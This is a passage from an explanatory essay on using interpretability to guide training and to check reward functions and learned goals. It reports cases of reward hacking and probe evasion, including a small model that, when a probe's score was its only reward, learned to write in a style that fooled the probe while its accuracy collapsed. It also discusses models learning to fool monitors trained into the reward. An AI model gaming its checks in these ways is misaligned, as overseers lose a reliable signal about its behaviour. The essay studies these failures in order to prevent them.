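The worst group is the one that the classifier labels least accurately out of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. Concept bottleneck probing, a rival method, classifies a text by how closely the model's representation of it matches a list of concepts. After SHIFT, the classifier's answers matched gender about half the time, as they would if it ignored gender, so SHIFT removed nearly all of its dependence on gender. With further training, the classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced labels.

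SHIFT needed features that people could interpret. The researchers tried to judge neurons instead, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. They then picked 55 neurons to remove using the balanced labels, which SHIFT doesn't use, and accuracy was still only 75.5%. When they used those labels to pick 55 features, accuracy was 88.5%, the same as with human judgement, but the score for the worst group was lower.

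This is some of the best evidence for the argument from teaching. The training labels didn't show whether the target was profession or gender, and 67 judgements supplied that information. The person judging didn't have to suspect beforehand that gender was involved, only to recognise it on seeing it. But gender is easy to recognise, and the researchers did the judging themselves. In many real tasks, a developer could also collect examples that separate the two possible targets, such as biographies of male nurses, and do without SHIFT. It is most useful where nobody can get such examples. Marks and colleagues have in mind language models trained on human approval, where good behaviour and an evaluator's approval may coincide throughout training but differ on harder tasks.

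The method is also limited by its sparse autoencoders. They left between 1% and 15% of the variation in Pythia's activations unexplained, and nobody can judge what is in that remainder. A larger model needs its own sparse autoencoders, which take a lot of computing power to train.

### Switching a concept off during fine-tuning

SHIFT repairs a classifier that has already learned the wrong thing. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to prevent such mistakes during fine-tuning, when an existing model is trained further on a narrower set of examples. The model may learn more from these examples than its trainers intended. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

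The trainers first choose directions in the model's activations that represent the concepts they don't want it to use. They can find these with a sparse autoencoder and read the labels, as in SHIFT. During fine-tuning, they remove each direction from the activations. If h is the list of activations and d is a direction of length 1, the later layers receive

h′ = h − (h · d)d

which contains nothing along d. The model still has to fit the examples, but a stronger signal along d no longer helps it do so, and training has to find some other way. Afterwards the trainers stop removing d and use the model normally.

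The trainers need no new examples for this, but their directions must cover the whole concept. If the model can also express the concept along another direction, it may learn it there.

### A probe's reading as the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Scoring is easy for arithmetic but takes more work for factual claims, which someone has to look up. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) replaced most of these lookups with probes. The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools.

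The researchers wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open language model from Google, to hallucinate less, meaning to present fewer false claims as fact. Gemma answered prompts from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long, factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, picked out the checkable claims in those answers and used web search to mark them as supported or false. The researchers then trained two probes on Gemma's activations to imitate Gemini, one to find claims and one to judge whether they were supported.

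When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma can maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes, also trained on Gemini's grades, score the result, one for retractions and the other for corrections. The researchers multiply that score by the original Gemma's ratings for legibility and staying on topic to get the reward. They run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which reads what the model in training has written.

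After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of that reduction, 10 percentage points came from the model itself becoming less prone to hallucinate. Another 35 came from placing corrections in the middle of an answer, which seems to make the rest of the answer more cautious, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The full system samples 32 attempts at each correction and uses the probes to choose among them.

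The training contributed less than the headline figure suggests. Using the same probes to flag the original model's claims and placing corrections in its answers already reduced hallucinations by about 31%. The full system caught only 56% of the false claims the trained model made, and it handled 42% of those badly.

The gains don't seem to come from making fewer claims or getting worse at other tasks. Without corrections in its text, the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. It did about as well as before on standard benchmarks, although its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. However, Gemini also graded the final results, using much the same prompts and tools that had produced the probes' training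 labels. If Gemini tends to accept some kind of false claim, the probes may have learned to accept it too, and the evaluation would not show it. Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by checking labels by hand.

The clearest gain is lower cost. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the reward for the first 300 steps would have cost about $344,000, while the probes cost about $3,800, roughly a ninetieth as much. The experiment therefore shows that being able to read a model's internals can let the same spending on an expensive teacher support much more training. It is weaker evidence about human teachers, because the teacher here was another language model.

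### Choosing what to learn from each example

Goodfire wants to go further and let people choose what a model learns from an example. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), an essay by Goodfire's chief scientist, calls this intentional design. It describes a hypothetical model trained on simple maths problems solved in the voice of a pirate. Ordinary training would teach the model both the maths and the voice.

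The proposal is to split the update into labelled parts first. Training computes a gradient g, which shows how a small change in the model's activations would change its error. At each token (a word or part of a word), the method takes the dot product of the gradient with a feature's direction v and multiplies it by the strength f of that feature. The average over the text,

s = average of f × (v · g)

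estimates how strongly the example would affect that feature. In Goodfire's example, the features with notable scores include some for pirate speech, but also "encouraging and positive language" and phrases that begin with "So", which nobody meant to teach.

A user might write, "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate." The system would match the comment to the labels, drop the pirate parts of the update and keep the maths parts. It might also reverse the pirate parts, so that training on the text made the model talk less like a pirate. Goodfire imagines that a language model with a written set of principles could eventually make such choices for every example.

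Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient is not enough, as Goodfire points out. Training on the text still rewards pirate speech, so the model learns to produce it another way in later updates. The company says better algorithms exist and names two inspirations, concept ablation fine-tuning and gradient routing, which steers chosen lessons into chosen parts of a network. But the pirate example is an illustration with no test results, and Goodfire admits that one could solve the problem in other ways, such as by generating maths solutions in plain English. It also says its current techniques can shape only fairly simple behaviours.

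Filtering an update may fail even if most of it is labelled well. If a sparse autoencoder misses part of what the update teaches, or the label for that part is misleading, the filter won't remove it, and it will still change the weights. Training could then put more and more of an unwanted lesson into the parts the filter misses, because changes there can still lower the error.

### What a preference dataset teaches

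Features can also help before any training takes place. Developers often train a reward model on a preference dataset, which consists of pairs of answers and a record of which one people chose. The choices may reflect things the developers never asked for, such as a taste for jokes or long answers. Movva and colleagues (2025) put the question in the title of *What's In My Human Feedback?*

One simple way to find out is to measure the features of both answers in each pair, subtract one set from the other, and fit weights that predict the choice:

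score = β₁(f₁(A) − f₁(B)) + β₂(f₂(A) − f₂(B)) + …

A positive score predicts that people chose A. The score has the same form as the robot's reward function. If a feature labelled "jokes" had a large positive β, the developers would know that the data reward joking, and they could relabel or remove some of those pairs.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies a similar idea to a reward model. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the reward model's features, and the researchers sorted them by whether they matched or conflicted with human preferences. One feature that matched human preferences responded to structured, analytical content such as calculations and programming, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect.

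*SparseRM* (2025) looked for the features in Gemma-2-9b-it, another Google model, that best separated preferred from rejected answers on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Based on labels from a public catalogue, it considered four of the top ten features directly relevant to judging correctness: "WRONG, untrue remarks", "Negation or disagreement", "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling" and "Concluding or summarizing statements". The last label seems to describe an answer's form more than its truth. Perhaps the preferred answers in this dataset end differently, or the label describes the feature poorly. To find out, someone would have to change the feature and see how the model's judgements changed.

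### When training changes the reading

If engineers penalise the delivery robot whenever its distance reading falls too low, and training can adjust the perception part as well as the planner, the robot may learn to keep away from pedestrians. But training could also lower the penalty by making the perception part output larger distances. The robot would then crowd people as much as before while its readings looked safe. This is the main objection to training on interpretability signals, because developers would not get the better behaviour and would also lose their means of noticing the problem.

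Goodfire agrees that the simplest version fails. If developers train a probe to detect unwanted behaviour and then send gradients back through it, the model learns to fool the probe. One of the company's two answers is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a web page that summarises the paper, explains that no gradient can then reach the model through the probe, so the model learns to write text that scores well instead of rearranging its activations.

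The researchers ran the reward probes on both the original model's activations and the trained model's. The probes were equally good at choosing among attempted corrections, although this comparison used a single training run. Goodfire concludes that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. The experiment can't quite show that, because the probes read a frozen copy during training, so the model got no reward for changing its own representations. It does show that those representations didn't drift far enough to spoil the probes. The model could also have evaded the probes through its text alone, but Prasad and colleagues report that it improved its behaviour instead. They add that this might change with further training.

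Goodfire's other answer is to train with one set of tools and test with another, so that developers would still have an independent check on the finished model. The training tools have to run on every update, so they need to use little compute, and sparse autoencoders would be suitable. Before release, developers could use slower methods, such as AI agents that investigate a model's internals at length. Goodfire concedes that this is hypothetical. It also notes that many current tools share an assumption about how networks represent things, so they may miss the same problems.

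Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer, so results from elsewhere carry extra weight.

### A probe that made a bad reward

One such result comes from a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on a puzzle called Countdown. The model gets three or four numbers and has to combine them to reach a target, using each exactly once. A simple program can check any answer, so it is easy to see when a probe is wrong.

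Their probe read the model's activations at the end of its reasoning and predicted whether the answer would be right. Given one right and one wrong attempt, it scored the right one higher about 98% of the time. When the researchers sampled 16 attempts at each puzzle and kept the one the probe scored highest, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0%.

Then they made the probe's score the only reward. In one run they started with a model that reinforcement learning had already improved, and its accuracy fell from 55.0% to 23.6%. In another they started with the model from before that training, and accuracy fell from 29.0% to 7.3%. In both runs the probe's average score rose to about 0.99. The model that had already been trained seemed to really improve at first, and its accuracy diverged from its probe score only after about 30 steps.

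The models had learned to write in a style that the probe associated with correct solutions, which in its training data tended to use phrases such as "step by step" and "therefore". The researchers counted seven markers of this style. At least three appeared in 15% of attempts by the model trained with the exact checker, but in every attempt after the second run, whether right or wrong. One answer neatly combined 62, 58, 89 and 68 to get 84 when the target was 25.

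Yeung and Ramaswamy also used a frozen copy to read the text, although they replaced it each round with the latest version of the model. A permanently frozen copy might not have helped much, because the models gamed the probe mainly through what they wrote, which is a different failure from the robot's false distance reading. A frozen copy prevents a model from raising its score by changing its activations directly, but it can't stop the model from writing text that the probe scores too highly.

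The activations may have changed as well. Before training on the probe, pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction affected accuracy no more than pushing them in a random direction. After training, pushing along the probe's direction at one strength gave accuracy 8 percentage points higher than a random push. Yeung and Ramaswamy interpret this as a sign that training turned a mere correlate into something the model used. The evidence is weak because there were only about a hundred test cases and a stronger push had no effect.

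Two designs that still used the exact checker avoided the collapse. In one, the reward was the probe's score multiplied by the checker's, so a wrong answer could earn at most a tenth of the full reward. In the other, the probe chose four of the eight attempts for the model to learn from, and the checker scored them. Neither design improved accuracy by a clearly significant amount. Both are also hard to use on tasks where answers are hard to check, which is where probes would be most valuable.

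### What would settle the dispute

The two experiments differ in so many ways that they don't contradict each other directly.

| | Prasad and colleagues | Yeung and Ramaswamy |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma, 12 billion parameters | Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters |
| What the probe scores | Retractions and corrections of factual claims | Solutions to arithmetic puzzles |
| Copy that reads the text | The original model throughout | The latest model, reloaded each round |
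| Rest of the reward | Ratings for legibility and staying on topic | None |
| Training steps | 360 | 100 |
| Result | Fewer hallucinations | Accuracy collapsed |

Several of these differences could explain the result. The larger model may have had a better internal signal for truth, or the extra ratings may have prevented the easiest tricks. Gemma's corrections also had to name a specific mistake, which may leave less room for empty style than a page of arithmetic does. The number of steps is not a simple explanation, since the successful training was the longer one.

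Researchers could test these differences one at a time. If Qwen still collapsed with a permanently frozen copy, and Gemma still improved without the extra ratings, probe quality would be the likely explanation. Researchers could also train Gemma for much longer to see whether the probe's score and the truth eventually diverge, as they did for the better Qwen model after 30 steps.

In each case they would need to measure the behaviour and the probe's reading separately, with tools that had no part in the training. For hallucinations, this means using fact-checkers other than Gemini. If the answers become more accurate and a new probe's readings match the old one's, Goodfire's approach has worked. If the old probe's scores rise but the fact-checkers find no improvement, the objection is right for that setting.

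Developers could take precautions before the theory is worked out. Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Gemini check a random 1% of the outputs over 300 steps would cost about $3,400, a little less than the probes. Such a check would probably have exposed a collapse as large as Qwen's early on. They also suggest using the expensive checker whenever the probe's confidence is low. That would miss a model that has learned to produce outputs the probe scores wrongly with high confidence, so the random checks would still be needed.

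### Written feedback without interpretability

A capable language model can also take feedback in plain words. If a user says they dislike the pirate voice, the model can rewrite its answers without that voice or grade new answers against the complaint, and developers can then train on the results. The argument about bits applies to such feedback even when nobody has looked inside the model, so interpretability has to offer a further benefit.

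Feedback on internal features may give access to information that a model represents but doesn't express well when asked. Prasad and colleagues tested something close to this. They drew 256 attempted corrections for each hallucination from the untrained Gemma, then either let the probes choose the best or asked Gemma to grade its own attempts from 1 to 10. The probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. But the comparison was with a fairly small model giving numerical grades, not with a stronger model giving detailed written criticism. The probes had also learned from the grades of such a stronger model, so they are better seen as a low-compute approximation of its grading than as proof that it is unnecessary.

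A different weakness of written feedback is that someone has to notice the problem first. In the biographies, a person who knew that gender was a misleading cue could tell a capable model to ignore it, or have the model rewrite each text without names and pronouns. But the training labels were all correct, so a person who had seen only those would have found nothing to correct. SHIFT showed the person a list of 67 features, most of which were plainly irrelevant to the task.

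A capable model might also have noticed the correlation with gender if someone had asked it to look for suspicious patterns in the training set. Marks and colleagues compared SHIFT with other ways of editing a classifier but did not test this approach. A fair test would give one person the features and another person a capable language model. Both would get the same biographies and an hour to work, with no warning about gender.

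## Checking a reward function against what people intend

A system's "objective" can mean the reward its designers intend, which they may not manage to write down. It can also mean the reward model, which is an estimate of that reward learned from people's judgements, or the goal the trained system actually pursues, which may match neither. Comparing a learned reward with the intended one is easier than finding the trained system's goal, which takes other methods, because people can at least check how the reward model scores any outcome they choose.

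The argument for reading the learned reward function is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and two that fit equally well can assign different rewards in a situation that hasn't come up yet. If people can read the learned function, they can see the difference before it causes an accident.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, give two reasons for examining a system's learned reward function as well as its behaviour. First, when a trained robot behaves badly, an observer can't tell from its behaviour whether it learned the wrong reward or learned the right one and failed to maximise it. Second, a reward may be much simpler than the behaviour it produces. In an example they borrow from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a visitor to an unfamiliar city can't predict any of the turns a friend takes on the way to the airport, but can predict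 that they will arrive there. Michaud and colleagues expect this difference in complexity to grow, because AI systems will become more capable while people's objectives stay about as complicated as they are now.

### Two rewards that fit the same training

Suppose the delivery robot trains in a district where the pavements are always crowded and nobody walks on the roads. Let d be the robot's progress towards the customer in one step. Let p be 1 if a pedestrian is within one metre and 0 otherwise, and let s be 1 if the robot is on the pavement and 0 otherwise. In this district p equals s at every step, so two reward functions agree throughout training:

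R_A = d − 10p

R_B = d − 10s

The designers meant R_A. The robot moves to a town with a busy crossing, where it can roll forward off the pavement and brush past someone. For that move, d = 1, p = 1 and s = 0, so R_A gives −9 and R_B gives +1. If waiting scores 0, a robot with R_A waits and a robot with R_B pushes through.

For any number α, the function d − αp − (10 − α)s also matches the training data perfectly, and it gives a score of 1 − α at the crossing. The data are therefore consistent with any score there, and more data from the same district would not narrow the range.

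Behaviour alone leaves even more room, because an observer sees what the robot does but not its scores. Ng and Russell described the whole set of rewards that fit a given behaviour in 2000, and Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, restate the result for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Let Φ be the list of feature totals that the robot can expect after an action, with later ones counting for less. The weights w fit the behaviour if, in every situation,

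w · (Φ_chosen − Φ_other) ≥ 0

for every action the robot could have taken instead. Setting all the weights to zero satisfies every one of these inequalities, so any behaviour at all is consistent with a robot that cares about nothing.

Even unlimited data can leave the reward partly undetermined. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much each kind of data leaves undetermined. If people only compare complete journeys that the robot could make in its training district, their comparisons don't determine the reward for anything it can't reach there. Comparing imagined journeys over a crossing would distinguish R_A from R_B at once, but somebody would first have to think of including a crossing.

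Skalse and colleagues show that inconsistent people can reveal more than consistent ones. Suppose people choose the better of two journeys with a probability that grows with the difference in reward, as a standard model assumes. They might then pick it 73% of the time when it is better by one unit and 88% when it is better by two. With enough repeated answers, the robot could work out how much better one journey is, whereas people who always pick the better journey reveal only how the journeys rank. This advantage depends on people making errors in exactly the assumed pattern, and the researchers acknowledge that real data rarely fit such assumptions perfectly.

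The ambiguity is often harmless. If the robot will work where it was trained, most kinds of data determine the reward well enough to find the best behaviour. The ambiguity matters when the environment changes. Suppose customers in the training district answer the door half the time. A reward of 2 for an answered door and 0 for an unanswered one averages 1 per ring, and so does the reverse. The robot's behaviour depends on the average, so an observer can't tell which reward it has. In a town where customers answer nine times out of ten, the averages become 1.8 and 0.2, and a robot with the reversed reward would start looking for empty houses.

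Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose only such averages can be learned from the data, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes then change. Wherever they have changed, the learned reward can have any average value. The proof assumes that rewards may depend on an action's outcome. The result concerns all the rewards that fit the data, so a particular learning method may still happen to pick one that works well after the change.

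### Differences that don't matter

Reading a reward can also cause false alarms, because two reward functions can look different and still call for the same behaviour. The standard example is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. It changes a reward R into

R′ = R + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here Φ is a potential, a function that gives each state any number we like, rather than a list of feature totals. The discount γ is slightly below 1 and makes a reward count for a little less with each step the robot waits for it. Over a whole journey, each potential the formula adds on arrival cancels with the one it subtracts on the next step. Only the starting state's potential is left, which is the same whatever the robot does, so the best behaviour doesn't change.

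Suppose γ is 0.99 and the potential is 5 on lawns and 0 elsewhere. The robot then gets an extra 4.95 for driving onto a lawn, loses 0.05 for each further step on it and loses 5 for leaving. After discounting, these amounts cancel exactly, however long the robot stays, so an inspector who noticed the bonus for driving onto lawns would be alarmed needlessly.

A sensible comparison should ignore such differences. Gleave and colleagues designed one, called EPIC, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It first puts both rewards into a standard form that removes any potential shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between them over a chosen mix of situations, and turns this into a distance:

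D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the distance. Calculating it doesn't require training a robot, yet Gleave and colleagues proved that it limits how far the best behaviour under one reward can fall short of the best possible score under the other. In their experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true one also predicted how well the resulting policies would do, even in environments they hadn't seen.

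If a reward depends only on the state the robot ends up in, we can skip converting it to the standard form, because the conversion doesn't change the correlation. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this shortcut for tasks with a single goal to reach. The shortcut also lets us compare R_A and R_B by hand if d is always 1. Over the training situations, their correlation is 1 and their distance is 0. If one situation in a hundred is at the crossing, and the rest are split evenly between crowded pavements and empty roads, the distance is about 0.10. If one in ten is at the crossing, the distance is about 0.30. How reassuring a small distance is therefore depends on the mix of situations used to calculate it, and whoever chooses the mix has to think of including crossings.

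EPIC compares two reward functions using only the scores they give, without access to a network's internals. But one of the two has to be the true reward. Michaud and colleagues point out that this suits laboratory comparisons, where researchers know the true reward, but that in practice people use reward learning because they can't write that reward down.

### Finding out what a learned reward responds to

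Without a true reward to compare against, an inspector can study the learned reward on its own. Michaud and colleagues did this for neural networks they had trained to predict the reward in simple games. The networks learned from exact rewards and an expert's play, which should be much easier than learning from people.

In one game, an agent moves around a small grid and earns 1 point when it reaches a goal block, which appears in one of two opposite corners. The network received pictures of the grid from before and after each move. To compute the reward properly, it would have to find the goal in the earlier picture and check whether the agent covered that spot in the later one. Michaud and colleagues calculated how much a slight change to each pixel would change the output, and found that the network seemed to use only the later picture. They guessed that it had learned a shortcut. The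 goal disappears when the agent covers it, so the network could output 1 whenever the later picture showed no goal.

They tested the guess with pictures that would never occur in the game. When they removed the goal, the network output a value close to 1, as if the agent had just reached it. When they showed two goals with the agent covering one, the output was close to 0 instead of 1. With many goals on the grid, the output was negative.

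This supports the argument from checking, because the network was faulty even though it closely matched the true reward on the situations it trained on. But in a version of the game with two goals, agents trained on the faulty reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one. The faulty reward was about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best thing to do. It would fail badly in a game with an object that made all the goals vanish, because the agent would head for that object.

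Another network, trained on the video game Seaquest, responded mostly to the score on the screen. A network trained on Breakout responded to the ball, apparently because the score there changes one step too late to be useful. When Michaud and colleagues hid the Seaquest score, the network's reward predictions became much noisier, but an agent trained on them still earned 540 points, compared with 712 when the score was visible. Hiding the score also reduced the points earned by agents trained on the true reward, from 1,746 to 934, so the noisy predictions may not explain the first agent's drop.

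The methods therefore find real faults, but don't show which ones will change behaviour. Multiplying every reward by ten changes all the outputs without changing behaviour, whereas swapping the rewards of the best and second-best outcomes is a small change that may alter what the agent does. Michaud and colleagues also warn that their methods could create a false sense of security, because a learned reward may have problems that the methods don't reveal.

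An inspector needs access to the network to calculate each pixel's effect in this way, but can alter the pictures and read off the scores without it. In the grid game, examining the internals suggested where to look, and an ordinary behavioural test confirmed the suspicion. An inspector without access could have tried the same pictures, but would have had less reason to think of them.

### Scoring every one-word answer

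A more thorough approach is to test every possible input, which is feasible if the inputs are short. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten publicly available reward models each score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, in one word. This meant about 128,000 tokens for models based on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Google's Gemma.

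Two models from the same developer ranked answers very differently. One put "love" and "wonder" near the top, and slurs and words for violence and cruelty at the bottom. The other ranked "freedom" above "love" and put fragments of computer code among the worst answers. It also scored "homosexuals" lower than almost any other token. Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appeared mostly in answers that people had rejected as unsafe, so the models learned to penalise the words themselves.

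This suggests that the underdetermination of rewards is a practical problem as well as a theorem. All ten models were supposed to stand in for human preferences, and nine were in the top twenty of a public ranking, but they disagreed substantially. Their positions in the ranking and the language models they were built from together accounted for about 80% of the pattern of agreement between them. The preference data probably leave some of the reward undetermined, and tendencies inherited from the original language model fill the gaps. The evidence is indirect, because the models differed in other ways too.

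The scores also depended on how common a word was, although a reward model is supposed to judge quality. When the question was about the best thing ever, common words scored higher in all ten models. Common English words also tend to be positive, and after Christian and colleagues allowed for emotional tone, the effect was clear in only two models. It was clear in eight when the question was about the worst thing ever.

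When the question was positive, the models were usually better at distinguishing between positive words than between negative ones. Christian and colleagues suggest this may be because developers collect preferences by asking people which answer is better, not which is worse. A reward model may then learn fine distinctions between good answers but only coarse ones between harmful answers.

Scoring every token requires no access to the model's internals, so it is a strong rival to interpretability. It revealed the penalty on identity words without anyone having to suspect it first. But longer answers are too numerous to test exhaustively, since 128,000 tokens already give more than 16 billion two-token answers. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used a search guided by the model's gradients, which does require access to internals, and reported similar biases.

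### A reward model made of labelled features

Developers can also build the reward model so that people can read it. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) describes earlier attempts to do this by learning rewards as decision trees or by transforming a neural network's reward into a simpler, equivalent one. It cautions that these readable forms can make the reward perform worse.

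SARM, the design in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, brings a language model's reward close to the form of the robot's. Its developers cut a Llama model in half and attach a sparse autoencoder's encoder at the cut. The encoder turns the activations at the last token of an answer into feature strengths z, and the reward is

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

The developers freeze the encoder, then train the weights and the remaining half of the language model on ordinary preference data. The largest version has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 contribute to any one answer. Although 192 is several times the number of terms in the pneumonia model, an inspector can sort them by size and read the largest. The features labeled "Derogatory and offensive" and "Harmful actions and advice" both had negative weights, as they should.

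The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, which tests how well reward models pick the better answer. An ordinary reward model built from a Llama model of the same original size scored 71.8, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 72.3. So a reward model can be readable without being less accurate. The two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2, lower than all the other models compared, but none of those was an ordinary reward model of their size.

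GPT-4o's labels for the features are less convincing. The example passages for "Ethical considerations" include a sentence about equality and respect, but also a stock closing line inviting further questions. Those for "Derogatory and offensive" include a mild joke about sausages. If the ethics feature also responds to polite closing lines, the model rewards politeness too, and an inspector who trusts the label will approve the feature without noticing. The lower half of the language model also kept training after the encoder was frozen, so it could have learned to pass extra information through a feature, as happens with leakage in concept bottleneck models.

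The developers picked the feature most closely associated with safe answers in one dataset, changed its weight and scored the answers in another. The scores of safe answers to safety questions rose clearly, while the scores of all other answers hardly changed. A feature's weight can't affect answers in which the feature is inactive, so the result really shows that the feature was active mainly in safe answers to safety questions. The experiment did not test how a language model trained on these scores would behave.

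A readable reward still doesn't explain why a system values a particular plan. The robot's planner may give a detour a high value because the detour avoids lawns or because it avoids people. A forum post, *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, proposes to predict each part of the reward separately and add the predictions together only when the system compares plans. An inspector could then see which part made the detour attractive. The post estimates that this would take a few per cent more computation, but it describes itself as brainstorming and reports no experiments.

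### A driving test for values

Brown and colleagues ask whether a person could check a robot's values without reading its reward function, as an examiner can pass a learner driver without looking inside the driver's head. They want a short set of test questions that any robot with the right values would pass and any other robot would fail. They count a robot as aligned if its behaviour is the best possible under the person's reward function. This is easier to establish than the robot's exact reward function, because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour.

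The test starts from the person's own reward. For each situation, the tester works out which actions are best and what features each action leads to. A robot with weights w′ passes if

w′ · (Φ_best − Φ_worse) > 0

for every pair of a best action and a worse one. The strict inequality excludes the robot that cares about nothing. Many of these conditions are redundant, so the tester can drop them. If the robot will disclose its weights, one query is enough. If it gives only the reward for particular states, the tester needs at most one query per feature to work the weights out. The robot can also answer questions about which of two journeys it prefers, and then nobody needs access to its internals.

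The tests can be short. In a small grid world where the robot should reach a goal and stay out of the water, two questions were enough. They checked that the robot would rather reach the goal than wander on land, and would rather be on land than in water. In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues reduced 100 preferences from a simulated person to a test. One such test classified every reward correctly with six questions. In a first pilot with real people's preferences, the accuracy was 72%.

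These results depend on three strong assumptions. The robot is rational, meaning that it always chooses an action that maximises some fixed reward. Its answers come from the same reward as its actions, and that reward is a weighted sum of features that the person and the robot share. Brown and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the robot, a tester who sees only its actions can't certify exact alignment from any finite number of observations. For example, a robot that chooses at random between a right and a wrong action would pass a test of ten such choices about once in a thousand attempts. A robot that behaves well only when it recognises a test would be a worse problem, and the results don't cover it because they assume rationality.

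The assumption that the robot and the tester share features is the hardest to check from outside. Brown and colleagues reply that features can be as complex as necessary, and that other researchers have built robots that detect when their features can't explain a person's feedback and request new ones. Brown and colleagues also expect the test to be useful when the features match only roughly. Still, interpretability may be the most direct way for a tester to find out whether the robot's "pedestrian" feature is the same as their own, since that depends on the robot's internals.

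The test also can't distinguish R_A from R_B in the delivery robot's training district, where p and s always change together. Every condition in the test there depends only on the sum of their weights, which is −10 for both R_A and R_B, so R_B passes even if the robot discloses its weights. That verdict is correct for the district, but at the crossing a single question would separate the two, such as whether the robot would rather wait or push past. Brown and colleagues prove that two carefully built environments are enough to check a rational robot for every environment with the same states and reward, but the tester must be able to construct any environment and see everything the robot would do in it.

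### Reading a fault from a familiar situation

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023) object in *Verification and Learning Using Explanations* that Brown and colleagues' test can't check how a robot will behave in situations missing from its training, and that it detects a wrong reward without correcting it. Their example is a self-driving car that learns from a driver who stops for a pedestrian walking two dogs. The car might learn to stop for pedestrians and ignore dogs, only for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for anything, even leaves. All four rewards fit the data. The driver meant to teach the car to stop for pedestrians or dogs, but the data contain no dogs on their own.

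In this method, a person picks a situation and asks the car to explain its reward there. The car gives the reward and how much each feature contributed to it. If the person rejects the explanation, the car offers explanations from other rewards that fit the data, and the person picks the closest. The car updates its beliefs and the process repeats. For example, the explanation for the familiar pedestrian with dogs might show that the dogs contributed little. The person can then see that the car may not stop for a dog alone, even though that situation has not come up.

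For the delivery robot, an explanation of an ordinary step on a crowded pavement would work the same way. Both rewards give −9 for a step with d = 1. The 10-point penalty comes from the pedestrian under R_A, but under R_B it comes from the pavement, where the robot is supposed to be. An inspector can see that R_B is wrong without thinking of a crossing, which is the best reason to read a reward as well as test it.

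Mahmud and colleagues report that their method learned well-aligned rewards in five test domains, and that extra demonstrations or comparisons did not always improve the reward. However, the method needs accurate explanations. Each explanation covers a single situation, and the same feature may affect a complex reward differently in other situations.

### No master copy of human values

All these checks need a standard to compare the learned reward with, and nobody has a written statement of human values that could serve as one. Michaud and colleagues expect people's objectives to be too complicated to describe by hand. People also disagree about what they want a system to do. Someone waiting for a parcel may want the delivery robot to hurry, while the people it passes on the pavement want it to slow down.

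Researchers can compare a reward model with human judgments collected independently of its training data. Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where people see two things with Wikipedia pages and choose which they rank higher. It had collected about 1.8 million choices from 12,515 users on 7,530 items. These choices record the tastes of volunteers on one website, and some items have far more ratings than others. Ranking two things is also a different task from saying what an AI system should do.

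People can often recognise a mistake in a reward function without a complete standard of what is right. They don't need a theory of value to object when a reward model penalises the mention of a minority, or when a robot's reward treats the pavement as the problem. Reading a reward function is therefore better for finding faults than for certifying that there are none.

Inspection is also better at finding wrong terms than missing ones. If the robot's reward function has no feature for dogs, every listed feature may still be sensible and every weight may have the right sign. To notice the omission, the inspector has to think of dogs unprompted, just as someone writing a test would.

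## Checking what goals a trained policy or language model has

The delivery robot's planner uses its reward function to choose every movement, so an inspector can learn the robot's goal by reading the function. Most trained systems don't work this way. Reinforcement learning needs the reward function only during training, and the finished policy need not contain a copy of it. If another goal would have earned the same score throughout training, the policy may have learned that goal instead, even if the reward function is exactly what the designers intended.

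### The mouse, the cheese and the corner

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to steer a mouse through mazes. The network earned a reward only when the mouse reached a piece of cheese, which was what the researchers wanted. But in every training maze, the cheese was in the top right corner. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the mouse ignored it and ran to the corner.

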